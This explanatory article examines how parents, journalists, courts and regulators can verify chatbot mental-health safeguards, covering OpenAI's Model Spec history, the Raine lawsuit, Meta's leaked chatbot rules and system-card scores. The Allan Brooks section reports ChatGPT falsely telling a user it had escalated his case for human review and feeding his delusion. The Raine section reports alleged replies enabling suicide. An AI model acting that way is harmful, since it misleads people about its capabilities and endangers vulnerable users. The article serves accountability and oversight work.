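# How outsiders can check AI companies' claims about mental-health safeguards

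## What the safeguards are and what an outsider can see

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer messages in ordinary language. People use them for homework, code and office work, and some also tell them about loneliness, an eating disorder or a wish to die. The companies have built safeguards for those conversations. A safeguard is any measure meant to protect the user, such as the way a company trains its model (the program that writes the replies), a hotline number on the screen or a text message to a parent.

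The companies say that their chatbots recognise distress and will not help with self-harm, and that parents will hear about an emergency. Parents, journalists, courts and regulators have reason to check these claims, but most of the evidence is on the companies' own servers. How much an outsider can check depends a good deal on the safeguard, because some safeguards appear on a user's screen and others never do.

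### How many people this concerns

The estimates for ChatGPT come from OpenAI. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so this was roughly 1.2 million people a week. ABC7 News ran the headline *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. By September 2026 OpenAI was claiming over 1 billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, a review from the non-profit Common Sense Media. If the share has not changed, that would be at least 1.5 million people a week.

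OpenAI also estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added to get a total. The suicide estimate, also 0.15%, is based on what people write, not what they go on to do, so it does not mean that 1.5 million people are about to attempt suicide.

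OpenAI called these its best current estimates and said they might change materially. A hypothetical example shows why. If a detector found 99% of the users in the 0.15% and wrongly flagged 1% of everybody else, then among a million users it would catch 1,485 of the 1,500 real cases. It would also flag 9,985 other people, so only about one flag in eight would be right. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. Every automatic safeguard faces this trade-off, because a detector that requires stronger evidence triggers fewer needless warnings but misses more people in danger.

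### One message through the layers

Suppose a 15-year-old in the United States has been chatting for two hours on a ChatGPT account linked to her mother's, and then writes that she wants to die. Several safeguards may act on that message, some at once.

One safeguard, the system prompt, was in place before the girl typed anything. It is a set of instructions that the company gives the model ahead of the user's first message. Anthropic includes guidance on sensitive conversations in Claude's system prompt and publishes the text, so anyone can read what Claude is supposed to receive. ChatGPT has a mode for teenagers, which the Youth AI Safety Institute describes as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features rather than a separate model. The girl's message may therefore reach the model with different instructions from an adult's. Only the company's records could show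 which instructions were in force that evening, because her screen does not show this.

The reply comes from the trained model. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that since early 2023 the company has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language. The models should also refer people who express suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line in the US, Samaritans in the UK, or an online directory of helplines elsewhere. The girl can read the reply, save it and show it to someone, but she cannot tell which layer produced it, because a kind refusal with a hotline number looks the same whether it came from training, the system prompt or a substitute model. The difference between layers also affects what published test results show. Anthropic runs its evaluations of suicide and self-harm conversations without the system prompt, to get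 a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies, so the scores describe the trained model and not the product people use.

Her two hours of chatting also matter, because OpenAI admitted in the same post, dated 26 August 2025, that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly names a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. The post appeared on the day the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to take his life. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025) quotes OpenAI as offering its sympathies and saying it was reviewing the filing. The admission is specific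 enough to help anyone checking a safeguard, since it implies that a good answer to a first message is weak evidence of how the chatbot will answer the two-hundredth.

OpenAI has since worked on this weakness. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and can use in later chats. It also reported safer answers in long conversations, based on internal tests that OpenAI had designed to be hard. If the girl had hinted at suicide the week before, such a note might change tonight's answer, but OpenAI doesn't describe any screen where she could read it.

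A classifier is a separate model that runs alongside the main one and flags messages or accounts, for example for self-harm risk. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors. Anthropic uses one to detect when a Claude user might need outside help, including in conversations about a fictional suicide. Users see only a classifier's effects. If nothing happens after an alarming message, the classifier may not have been running on that account, it may have scored the message too low, or it may have flagged the message and a later step failed. An outsider can't tell which of these happened. OpenAI has acknowledged that some content got through because the classifier underestimated its severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. The scores, the thresholds and the dates of any threshold changes are all internal.

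The message may also go to a different model from the one the girl selected. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced a plan to send a conversation to a reasoning model when its system detects signs of acute distress. The reasoning model takes longer to answer and, in the company's testing, follows safety guidelines more consistently. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that the switch is temporary and happens message by message, and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. Users otherwise get no notice of the switch, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A person in crisis would therefore have to think of asking, and then rely on the chatbot's description of itself. OpenAI's routing records would be stronger evidence.

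A hotline banner is much easier to check. On Claude, a flag from the classifier brings up a panel that offers a chat with a trained professional, a helpline to call and resources for the user's country. ThroughLine, which maintains a verified network of helplines, supplies the list. ChatGPT has a similar panel headed "Help is available". A screenshot can capture either panel. It helps to record the banner separately from the wording of the reply, because a model can write a poor answer beneath a good banner, and a tester who copies only the text will miss the banner.

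Because the girl's account is linked, OpenAI may also send her mother a parental alert by email, text message or push notification. According to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the alert briefly describes the concern but includes no transcript, and support staff cannot provide one. The mother would know when an alert came, but not which message prompted it or whether earlier messages should have. This all depends on OpenAI knowing that the user is a teenager. If someone has signed up as an adult, the teen protections depend on age prediction, an estimate based on signals such as usage patterns and conversation topics. The user can see the account's settings, but OpenAI does not share the estimate behind them.

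OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), which announced the alerts, says that a small team of specially trained people reviews each case the company's systems detect, and that the company contacts the parents if there are signs of acute distress. If the reviewers decide that a case is not serious, the family never learns about it.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a related feature for adults, who can name a friend or relative for the company to notify. When the automated system detects a serious concern, the user sees a notice that OpenAI may contact that person. Human reviewers then check the case, which the company aims to do in under an hour, and the contact may receive a message only after that review. The notice helps an outside tester locate a failure, because its absence suggests that detection failed, and if it appears but no message follows,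 the likely cause is the review or the delivery. OpenAI's description of parental alerts does not mention a similar notice to the teenager, so when a parent hears nothing, an outsider cannot tell which step failed.

### Existence, operation and effect

"ChatGPT alerts parents when a teenager is in danger" combines three claims, about the safeguard's existence, operation and effect, and each needs its own evidence. The claims are that the company had deployed the safeguard for this kind of account on the date in question, that it triggered when it should have, and that it made users safer.

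Suppose the mother links the accounts on Monday and sees that notifications are on. Her daughter writes the message at 9 p.m. on Tuesday. If no alert comes, the safeguard existed but did not operate. If the alert comes the next morning, it operated, but perhaps too late to help. If the alert comes at 9:20 p.m. and the mother goes upstairs, it may well have had an effect, though we can't tell from a single family what would have happened without it.

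A safeguard may not yet exist on an account even when its setting is switched on. OpenAI's help page now tells parents that after they link accounts it "may take up to a few hours" before alerts can be sent. During those hours the setting is on, but the alert cannot reach anyone. This delay was central to a dispute in October 2026, after Common Sense Media's testers had received no alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. OpenAI replied that most of the testing might have finished before activation was complete, according to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. In effect, OpenAI was saying that the alert did not yet exist on those accounts, while the testers were saying that it existed but did not work.

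Company figures mostly measure how safeguards operate. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that unsatisfactory responses had fallen by 65% to 80% across several mental-health areas. It counted a response as unsatisfactory if the response did not fully comply with the company's own written guides to good behaviour. These figures do not show whether the people who received the better responses were any safer.

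A more recent figure comes closer to measuring a safeguard's effect. Geo News reports OpenAI's finding that in nearly half of the teen conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. But many chats end within any given five minutes, so isolating the reminder's effect would require knowing how often similar teenagers stopped at the same point without seeing it. OpenAI could make that comparison by withholding the reminder from some users at random, but outsiders could not because they don't control who sees it.

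### Who can reach which evidence

The table ranks the evidence by how hard it is to get. In it, a "system card" is the document a company publishes with a model to report its safety tests, and "discovery" is the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand the other's documents, data and testimony.

| Evidence | Who can reach it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents: announcements, help pages, system cards, published system prompts | Anyone | What the company promised, and when |
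| Ordinary accounts | Anyone who signs up, including researchers and journalists | Whether a safeguard triggers in a test |
| Users' own chat exports | The user, and people with whom the user shares them | What the chatbot wrote to a real person |
| Internal records: policies, thresholds, test results, incident reports | Employees; opponents in court through discovery; regulators with legal powers; auditors whom the company admits | What the company knew and decided |
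| Production logs: classifier scores, routing decisions and review times from real traffic | Authorised employees; courts, regulators and auditors only for the parts they obtain | How often a safeguard operated across the whole user base |

Parents rank lower here than many of them might expect. Linking accounts gives them settings and occasional alerts, but OpenAI says explicitly that it does not give them access to a teenager's conversations. Unless the teenager shows a parent the chat or hands over an export, the parent has about the same evidence as a stranger with a test account. An export preserves the words of a conversation but may not show whether a banner appeared beside them.

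Production logs are harder to get than test results from an ordinary account, but they are not always better evidence. A tester writes the messages and so knows in advance which ones should trigger a safeguard. Production logs show which conversations the classifier flagged, but reviewers have to find the ones it missed among all the others. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking, so a reviewer who read 10,000 random messages would expect to find about five such messages. A credible estimate of missed cases therefore requires either a very large sample or an efficient sampling method, along with clinicians to judge the messages and permission to read very private conversations.

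The logs also record only what happens in the app. They can show that the girl saw the number for 988, but not whether she called it, which only she and perhaps the hotline would know.

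## Establishing what was promised and which rules applied

To show that a safeguard failed, a tester first needs to know what the company promised and which rules it had set for its chatbot at the time. Both can be hard to determine because companies make vague promises and revise their rules every few months.

### Turning a statement into a claim that could fail

OpenAI's safety summaries are short notes that carry earlier warning signs into later chats. In a 2026 post about them, OpenAI wrote that it had trained ChatGPT to use such context more carefully, so that it can "better recognize when added caution is needed and respond appropriately". It is hard to think of a test result that would contradict this claim, because "better" has no baseline, nobody outside knows who decides when caution is needed, and almost any polite reply could pass as appropriate. But OpenAI also gave examples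 that a tester can look for in a transcript, such as refusing to provide details or redirecting the user toward something safer.

A tester needs to record the promise's exact wording, page and date, along with the product, the model version, the country, the user's age group, the trigger, the promised action and any exceptions. A mistake about any of these can spoil a test. The model version is the easiest to get wrong, because the name on the screen may stay the same when the model changes. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company decided in June 2025 to withdraw a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because monitoring tools had detected a rise in content flags. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models, so a single chat may contain replies from two models.

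Exceptions need the most care, because a company that promises to act "in limited high-risk situations" can explain any missing alert by saying the situation did not qualify. The tester should find out before testing which situations count, or at least record that the company would not say.

With those gaps filled, OpenAI's sentence might become:

> An adult in the United States tells ChatGPT on Monday that she intends to kill herself. On Tuesday, in a new chat on the same account, she asks the default model for information that is risky only because of what she said on Monday. In at least nine out of ten trials of this scenario, ChatGPT will withhold the information or direct her to help. It will do so more often than on an account without the Monday chat.

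The second account is needed to tell whether the notes made a difference, because a very cautious chatbot might withhold the information from everybody. A full record would also include the test dates and the model version.

The tester chose nearly everything specific in the new sentence. OpenAI did not promise nine out of ten, for example. It also keeps the notes for a limited time, so a tester who waited a month might be testing an expired note. If ChatGPT failed, OpenAI could fairly reply that it never made this exact promise. The best protection is to publish the sentence before the test and invite the company to correct it. If the company answers "eight out of ten, within a week", it has made a much better promise than its original one.

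Some promises are easier to check. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. Anyone can look for those tests in the models' system cards.

Other promises go out of date quickly. OpenAI first planned to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. On 3 October 2025 it switched to GPT-5 Instant for users who had not selected a reasoning model themselves, saying that this faster model now handled such conversations just as well. If GPT-5 Instant answered one of these users in acute distress that November, OpenAI was keeping its current promise, but a tester working from the earlier announcement would have recorded a failure.

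Lawyers already keep the kind of dated record that testers need. On its first page, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI cites the company's parental-controls page and gives the date the lawyers last opened it. The date matters because a page may not show exactly when it was updated. OpenAI's release notes, for example, say "Updated: 2 days ago" at the top, so a screenshot doesn't establish the date of the update unless whoever took it also noted the day.

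### Reconstructing the rules for a past date

For OpenAI, the main source is the Model Spec, a public document in which the company describes how its models should behave. Each version has a date, and old versions stay online, so a reader can compare one with the next line by line. In OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company said it would publish versions on the code-sharing site GitHub but would not write a blog post about every update. People who follow only its news page may therefore miss a change. These are the versions that matter most for mental health:

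| Date of version | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | First draft, with guidance to stay in conversations about mental health |
| 12 February 2025 | Separate headings for self-harm and for mental-health support, each with a level of authority |
| 11 April 2025 | New version, dated the day Adam Raine died |
| 12 September 2025 | Highest level of authority renamed from "Platform" to "Root"; new approach to refusals |
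| 27 October 2025 | Self-harm section extended to delusions and mania; new section on users' real-world ties |
| 18 December 2025 | New principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | Clearer guidance on relationships with teenagers; new section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits" |

The table makes some tests easier to judge. If ChatGPT encouraged a user's delusion in September 2025, it may have behaved badly, but a critic could not say it violated the October wording. A chat with a 15-year-old in January 2026 is covered by principles that OpenAI had not yet published in November.

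Release notes record some of the changes made between versions. On 22 January 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it had updated the system prompt that sets GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality, to make the model more conversational. The note describes the intended effect but, unlike Anthropic's published prompts for Claude, does not give the wording. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI had committed to further transparency when it adapts its models' behaviour in significant ways, for example through system messages. Without the wording, users could not check the January change against the rules on self-harm or emotional reliance.

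Help pages are harder to reconstruct because companies often overwrite them. Web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keep dated copies, but only from the days they saved the page. If a promise is missing from a copy made on 3 March but appears in one made on 20 March, the company added it at some point in those 17 days, and an incident on 10 March could have happened before or after the change.

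Even a complete set of dated texts may not show which rules a particular model was following. In the spec dated 12 February 2025, OpenAI told its models to follow the version they were trained on and to ignore earlier and later ones. It also acknowledged that the models in use did "not yet fully reflect" the document. A new version therefore did not change ChatGPT's behaviour on the day it came out. The next version was dated 11 April 2025, and according to the Raine family's complaint, Adam's final exchange with ChatGPT took place in the early hours of that day. The February version is the more plausible guide to what OpenAI wanted from the model at the time, though only the company's training records could confirm this.

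OpenAI also gave its models instructions that the public could not see. Until September 2025, it gave its system messages the same authority as the highest rules in the Model Spec. Under the February version of the Spec, a later instruction could override an earlier one of equal rank, so a hidden message could in principle have changed a published rule. An outsider would need to see the messages to find out whether one did. Asking ChatGPT would not help, because OpenAI told its models to treat system messages and non-public policies as privileged and to neither confirm nor deny what they contain.

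OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine used, from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, so testers can no longer try it there. Anyone studying his case has to rely on saved conversations, dated documents and whatever evidence comes out in the lawsuit.

### OpenAI's rules on suicide and self-harm, 2022 to 2025

The Raine family's lawyers built part of their case on these dated documents. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025, alleges that before Adam's death OpenAI twice weakened its rules on suicide to keep users engaged. In Time's *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, Ostrovsky (2025) reported that the amendment changed the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. The case therefore depends a good deal on what OpenAI actually wrote.

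The earliest relevant guidelines, which the complaint reproduces, date from July 2022. When a user requested "inappropriate content", ChatGPT was to give a refusal such as "I can't answer that". This content included self-harm, which OpenAI defined as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" acts such as suicide. The family's lawyers argue that this required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide, even with someone who was only expressing suicidal thoughts. The quoted text is narrower, because a boy who writes that he wants to die is not asking for content that promotes suicide, although asking how to do it would come much closer to what the rule covered.

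OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. On mental-health topics, the assistant was now supposed to give users space "to feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources where applicable. It "should not change or quit the conversation". Ostrovsky found that the same guidance also included the rule that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The family also quotes this prohibition in its complaint, but argues that OpenAI had made engagement the primary directive, creating a contradiction the model could not resolve. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, told Time that giving a computer contradictory rules is bound to cause problems.

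The February 2025 text, as written, answers that argument. OpenAI had by then assigned each instruction a level of authority. "Do not encourage self-harm" was a Platform rule, which neither users nor outside developers could override. The advice never to change or quit the conversation was a User-level default, which gives way when it conflicts with a Platform rule. OpenAI also included an example in which a user asks about ways to die. In the approved reply, the assistant declines the request but continues the conversation, giving the 988 number and offering to keep listening.

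The complaint's account of the February changes is partly accurate and partly overstated. It says that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its category of "disallowed content". The February list it reproduces does omit them, but it is not clear that OpenAI had anything to remove. Ostrovsky describes that list as new in February. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists six rules for OpenAI's models, and none of them mentions self-harm. The earlier list that did mention it dates from 2022, and the family itself says OpenAI had already replaced those guidelines in May 2024.

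The lawyers' press summary, *News Alert* (2025), goes further than the complaint. It says the prohibition on encouraging self-harm was "downgraded" in February to taking care in risky situations and trying to prevent imminent harm. The February text contains those phrases, but it also keeps the prohibition, under its own heading and at the highest level of authority. The complaint acknowledges this and alleges that OpenAI knew the rule was ineffective. A journalist who quoted only the press summary would have misled readers about the rule.

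Still, the family is right about the direction OpenAI moved. The company went from recommending a short refusal to telling its model to stay and talk, and the February text lists changing the subject as a violation. That choice is defensible, since "I can't answer that" leaves a suicidal person without even a hotline number. But OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. A chatbot that never ends a conversation about suicide will have more long ones, so a rule against quitting may put vulnerable users in the conditions where the ban on encouragement is least reliable. This argument seems stronger than the claim that the rules contradict each other, although it also needs evidence that the rule did make conversations longer.

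The lawyers cite the timing as evidence, alleging that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to 300 a day in April, while the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. The increase followed the February revision, but Adam might have written more under any rules if his condition was getting worse. The complaint also calls the revision a "reprogramming" of ChatGPT, which makes the link sound more direct than it was. When OpenAI introduced the Model Spec, it called the document a first draft and said it would use it as guidelines for researchers and the people who train its models. To connect a revised sentence with a particular reply, the family would need to show how and when the revision entered the model's training. OpenAI's records of the messages its systems flagged, which are also part of the lawsuit, are more direct evidence of what the company could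 have known about Adam.

OpenAI has said little publicly about why it changed the text. It did not respond to Time. Dupré, in *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death*, asked the company why it made the changes and whether it consulted mental-health experts. A spokesperson offered sympathy to the family and listed current safeguards, including crisis hotlines, break reminders and parental controls, but answered neither question.

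In its court response that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said his full chats showed that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts from years before he used it (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI also argued that its terms barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without authorisation and limited its liability, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. Edelson replied that the company had ignored the two changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint used selective portions of the chats that needed more context, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. It does not mention the Model Spec either.

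If the replies quoted in the complaint are accurate and complete, some of them broke the rule OpenAI had published. For example, the lawyers allege that ChatGPT offered to draft Adam's suicide note, which is very hard to reconcile with a ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm. For that reply, the written rule looks adequate, and the failure was that the model did not follow it.

### Four gaps between policy and practice

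When a person in distress gets a bad answer, the evidence an investigator needs depends on the cause. The company may have an internal rule that differs from its public one, or it may have changed a rule without notice. The model may have broken a clear, current rule, or it may have misdescribed its own safeguards, so that the user believed help was coming.

Meta provides the best-documented example of a separate internal rule, although it concerns sexual content, not suicide. In August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages of rules for Meta's chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta's staff and contractors used the document when building and training the chatbots. It allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had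 approved the standards, according to Global News, which carried the Reuters report.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It told Reuters that the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", as quoted in PC Gamer, and that those policies prohibited content that sexualises children. *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*, citing Reuters, reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone also acknowledged inconsistent enforcement. Several departments had approved the document, though the passages may still have been a mistake. In a letter to Meta, Senator Edward Markey called it inexplicable that the rule had ever existed.

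Outsiders learned this from a leaked document and could not have found it by comparing Meta's public policies. Willison (2025) called such documents some of the best available documentation of how chatbots can be expected to behave, and regretted that companies keep them confidential. OpenAI says that its public Model Spec may omit details but is "fully consistent" with the behaviour it intends. A court or auditor could test that claim by comparing the spec with the instructions that OpenAI gives its trainers and graders.

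Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Without the leaked copy, nobody outside the company could have known about the old rule or the change. OpenAI revised its Model Spec publicly in 2024 and 2025, publishing both texts with their dates.

OpenAI confirmed an unannounced change in 2026, though to a general setting and not a mental-health safeguard. On 10 January it reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at some settings, and by mistake it also lowered the "Extended" setting, which users choose when they want more reasoning. OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February and disclosed the error in a release note dated the same day. For 25 days, anyone testing the model at "Extended" was testing a weaker version than they had reason to expect. It is not known whether the change affected answers to people in distress. But a safeguard's threshold could change by accident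 in the same way, so testers should repeat important tests and record the date of every run.

To show that a model broke a rule, an investigator needs the rule that applied when the model replied and enough of the transcript to show what led to the reply. One clear breach disproves a claim that the chatbot never does something, but it cannot show how often the problem occurs. That is why outside testers ran sets of prompts after OpenAI's October 2025 update.

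The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, shows how a chatbot can mislead people about its own safeguards. In more than 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a mathematical formula on which the fate of the world depended. When he began to see through the delusion, he tried to report what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI" and later said the conversation had been marked for human review as a high-severity incident. When Brooks asked for proof, the chatbot answered that the conversation had automatically set off an internal alert, according to Futurism.

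Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, studied the full transcript. He knew that ChatGPT could not do this, but he found its assurances so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether the chatbot had gained the ability since he left. Nolan (2025) reported in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that OpenAI confirmed it had not. The company told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress.

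OpenAI's confirmation covers what the chatbot could do but doesn't address the company's classifiers. Adler believes OpenAI had tools that could detect how heavily ChatGPT was validating Brooks, but that nobody had connected their signal to the rest of the safety process. An investigator would need the company's logs to see whether anything flagged the conversation. The transcript does show that a chatbot can describe an escalation in convincing detail when it has no means of starting one. ChatGPT may also be wrong when it names the model it is using.

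The false assurance could also have caused harm itself, because a user who thinks OpenAI's staff are already reviewing his case has less reason to contact anyone else. Brooks did write to the company's support team repeatedly, describing the psychological harm he had suffered. Adler found that most of the replies were generic or irrelevant, including advice on how to change ChatGPT's personalisation settings.

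## Reading the numbers in a system card

A failure rate can't be calculated from a single transcript like Brooks's, so the public relies mostly on the companies' own figures. OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs in system cards, usually in tables with a row for each kind of harm and a column for each model.

### What goes into a single score

The "mental health" row in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists 0.273 for the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model and 0.926 for the version that replaced it on 3 October. The metric, not_unsafe, is the share of outputs that do not break OpenAI's policy. The August model therefore broke the policy in about 73% of the test cases and the October model in about 7%.

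OpenAI made all the choices behind those numbers. It wrote the policy, which for this row covers conversations where the user may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania. It chose the test conversations, focusing on cases its existing models were handling badly. It supplied the grader, a language model used to judge whether each output broke the policy.

A company can reasonably use this to check whether a new model follows its rules better than the old one, but it is a poor measure of how often people get bad answers. OpenAI warns in the card that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

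It is unclear even what counts as a pass. In the blog post that accompanied the card, OpenAI gave scores of 27% and 92% for a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. These look like the card's figures truncated to whole percentages, but OpenAI describes them as compliance with its desired behaviour in the post and as the absence of disallowed content in the card. A vague, polite reply could contain no disallowed content and still fall short of the desired behaviour. The self-harm figures don't match either. The post has a rise from 77% to 91%, while the card has two self-harm rows, one rising from 0.874 to 0.933 and the other from 0.805 to 0.890. OpenAI presumably used different conversations or different grading for the post.

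A reader also needs to know which model was tested, on what settings, and with which other safeguards. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August 2026, it tested the new models without system-level safeguards, meaning protections outside the model such as classifiers. According to the system card for that update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI also ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because that setting covers the vast majority of use. Users could see fewer bad replies than these scores suggest if a classifier catches some of them.

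### Three measures of one update

OpenAI's published information about the October 2025 update supports three different estimates of how much the update reduced bad responses in mental-health conversations.

| Fewer bad responses | Which conversations | Compared with | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | Test cases chosen to be hard | GPT-5, August version | OpenAI's grading model |
| 65% | Difficult conversations in real traffic | GPT-5, August version | OpenAI, using its written guides |
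| 39% | Difficult conversations, 677 responses | GPT-4o | Clinicians |

The 90% comes from the card, where the failure rate fell from 0.727 to 0.074. All three figures can be true.

The hard test might show a bigger improvement than real traffic if the update works better on conversations like those in the test. Suppose that in some period the August model gave real users 20 bad responses, ten in conversations like those in OpenAI's test and ten in other kinds. If the update prevented nine of the test-like failures and four of the others, seven would remain. Bad responses would fall by 65% in real traffic, but the test would show a 90% drop.

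OpenAI had studied the kinds of cases in its test, so the update unsurprisingly helped most there. The selection of cases also affects the scores, because a test built from an old model's failures gives that model a low score by design. An equally good model that failed on different cases would score higher. Until someone adds them, the test also leaves out mistakes that only the new model makes.

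The clinicians' figure uses a different baseline, GPT-4o. That model does not appear in the card's table, so its score on the hard test is unknown. If the August GPT-5 handled these conversations worse than GPT-4o had, the October model would show a smaller improvement over GPT-4o than over the August model. For example, hypothetical failure rates of 10% for the August model, 5.7% for GPT-4o and 3.5% for the October model would give the 65% and the 39%. OpenAI has not published the real rates.

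The rates are missing for the clinicians' sample too, so the 39% reduction could be a fall from 40% to about 24%, or from 10% to about 6%. If half of the 677 responses came from each model, chance would be very unlikely to explain the first fall but could plausibly explain the second.

None of the three percentages shows how many people got a bad answer. By OpenAI's estimates, about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For simplicity, this example counts one response per person. If the August model answered 10% of these people badly, a 65% reduction would leave 19,600 people a week with a bad answer, compared with 1,960 if it answered 1% badly.

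OpenAI also reported a 65% reduction for self-harm in real use, which it attributed to "additional safeguards and the improved model" together. The figure is therefore a better guide to the product than any test of the model alone, but it is less useful for judging what the model's new training achieved.

### What disagreement among clinicians does to a score

OpenAI reports that clinicians who rated the same response agreed on whether it was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, so they disagreed in roughly one case in four.

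Some of the agreement may be due to chance. Two raters who each approve half of the responses at random will agree 50% of the time. If each approves 80% at random, they will agree 68% of the time, because both will approve in 64% of cases and both will reject in 4%. An agreement of 71% could be much better than chance or barely better, depending on what share of responses the clinicians approved. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" but does not report that share.

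A simple model shows how disagreement between clinicians affects a score. Assume that every response is either good or bad, and that each clinician independently judges it correctly with probability *a*. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is *a*² + (1 − *a*)². An agreement rate of 74%, the middle of OpenAI's range, gives *a* ≈ 0.85. A single clinician would then mistakenly mark down about 15% of a perfect chatbot's replies, giving it a score of about 85%. When an automated grader gives a model 97%, as OpenAI's did for emotional reliance, the model has met the company's written standard, but a clinician might give it a different score.

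The same errors make improvements look smaller. Suppose the true share of bad replies fell from 40% to 16%, a reduction of 60%. Clinicians who were wrong 15% of the time would report a fall from 43% to about 26%, a reduction of 39%. These inputs are hypothetical, but the clinicians' 39% may similarly understate how much better the October model was than GPT-4o.

Scoring replies against a correct answer doesn't work if clinicians disagree about what a good reply is. One psychiatrist may want the hotline number in the first sentence, while another thinks that will make the person stop talking. The company's policy follows one of these views. An automated grader applies that policy consistently, so it can detect small differences between models that would be lost in the variation among human ratings. But half of the clinicians may dislike the change that produced a two-point gain on its scale.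 If companies published how several clinicians rated each response, readers could see where they disagree.

### The same models with different scores

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) came out sixteen days after the October card. It again listed scores for the August and October versions of GPT-5, for comparison with the new models. Many of these scores differed from those in the October card, even though both older models had already been released.

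| Test | August model, October card | August model, November card | October model, October card | October model, November card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm/intent | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.933 | 0.893 |
| Self-harm/instructions | 0.805 | 0.858 | 0.890 | 0.943 |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.251 | 0.926 | 0.944 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.688 | 0.976 | 0.986 |

OpenAI's October scores show that the update cut failures on the self-harm/intent test by almost half, from 12.6% to 6.7%, but the November scores, in its next system card, show that the update made no difference. A journalist who cited the October result as evidence that ChatGPT had become safer would have been relying on a result that was not reproduced.

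On the other three tests, the comparison between the models was steadier than the August model's own score. Both models gained 5.3 points on self-harm/instructions, so the gap between them stayed the same. On emotional reliance, rescoring alone lowered the August model's failure rate from 49% to 31%, but the update removed about 95% of failures by either card's scores. On mental health, the reduction in failures grew slightly, from 90% to 93%.

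OpenAI does not explain the changes. It warned in October that the mental-health and emotional-reliance tests were new and might evolve, but the self-harm tests were older. It may have replaced some conversations, revised a policy or changed the grader. It did merge two rows about hate in the October card into one in November. The models' answers also vary from run to run. Only someone with access to the old answers and both graders could separate these causes.

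OpenAI doesn't say in either card's table how many conversations each row contained. Knowing this would narrow the possible explanations for a change in score. The October model lost four points on self-harm/intent. That would be four more failures in a set of 100 conversations, which could easily be chance, but 40 more in a set of 1,000, which would be much harder to dismiss.

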